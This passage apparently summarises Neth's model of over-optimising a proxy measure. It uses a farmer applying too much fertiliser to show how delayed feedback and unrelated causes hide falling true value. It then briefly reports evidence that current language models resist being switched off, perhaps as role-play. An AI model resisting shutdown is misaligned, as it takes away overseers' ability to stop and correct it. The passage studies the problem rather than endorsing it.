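Correction also depends on noticing the fall in true value in time. If each harvest's result arrived a season late, the farmer would have applied 16 units, for a value of −9.6, before learning that 8 was too many. True value can also change for unrelated reasons. A drought in the second season might persuade her to stop at 1 unit, and a run of good weather could hide the damage from using too much. Neth's model leaves out such causes, and he regards identifying the cause of a change as a hard problem in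 its own right.

Stopping an AI system also requires that it let people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks that getting systems to allow shutdown is arguably easier than finding the right proxy for every state of the world.
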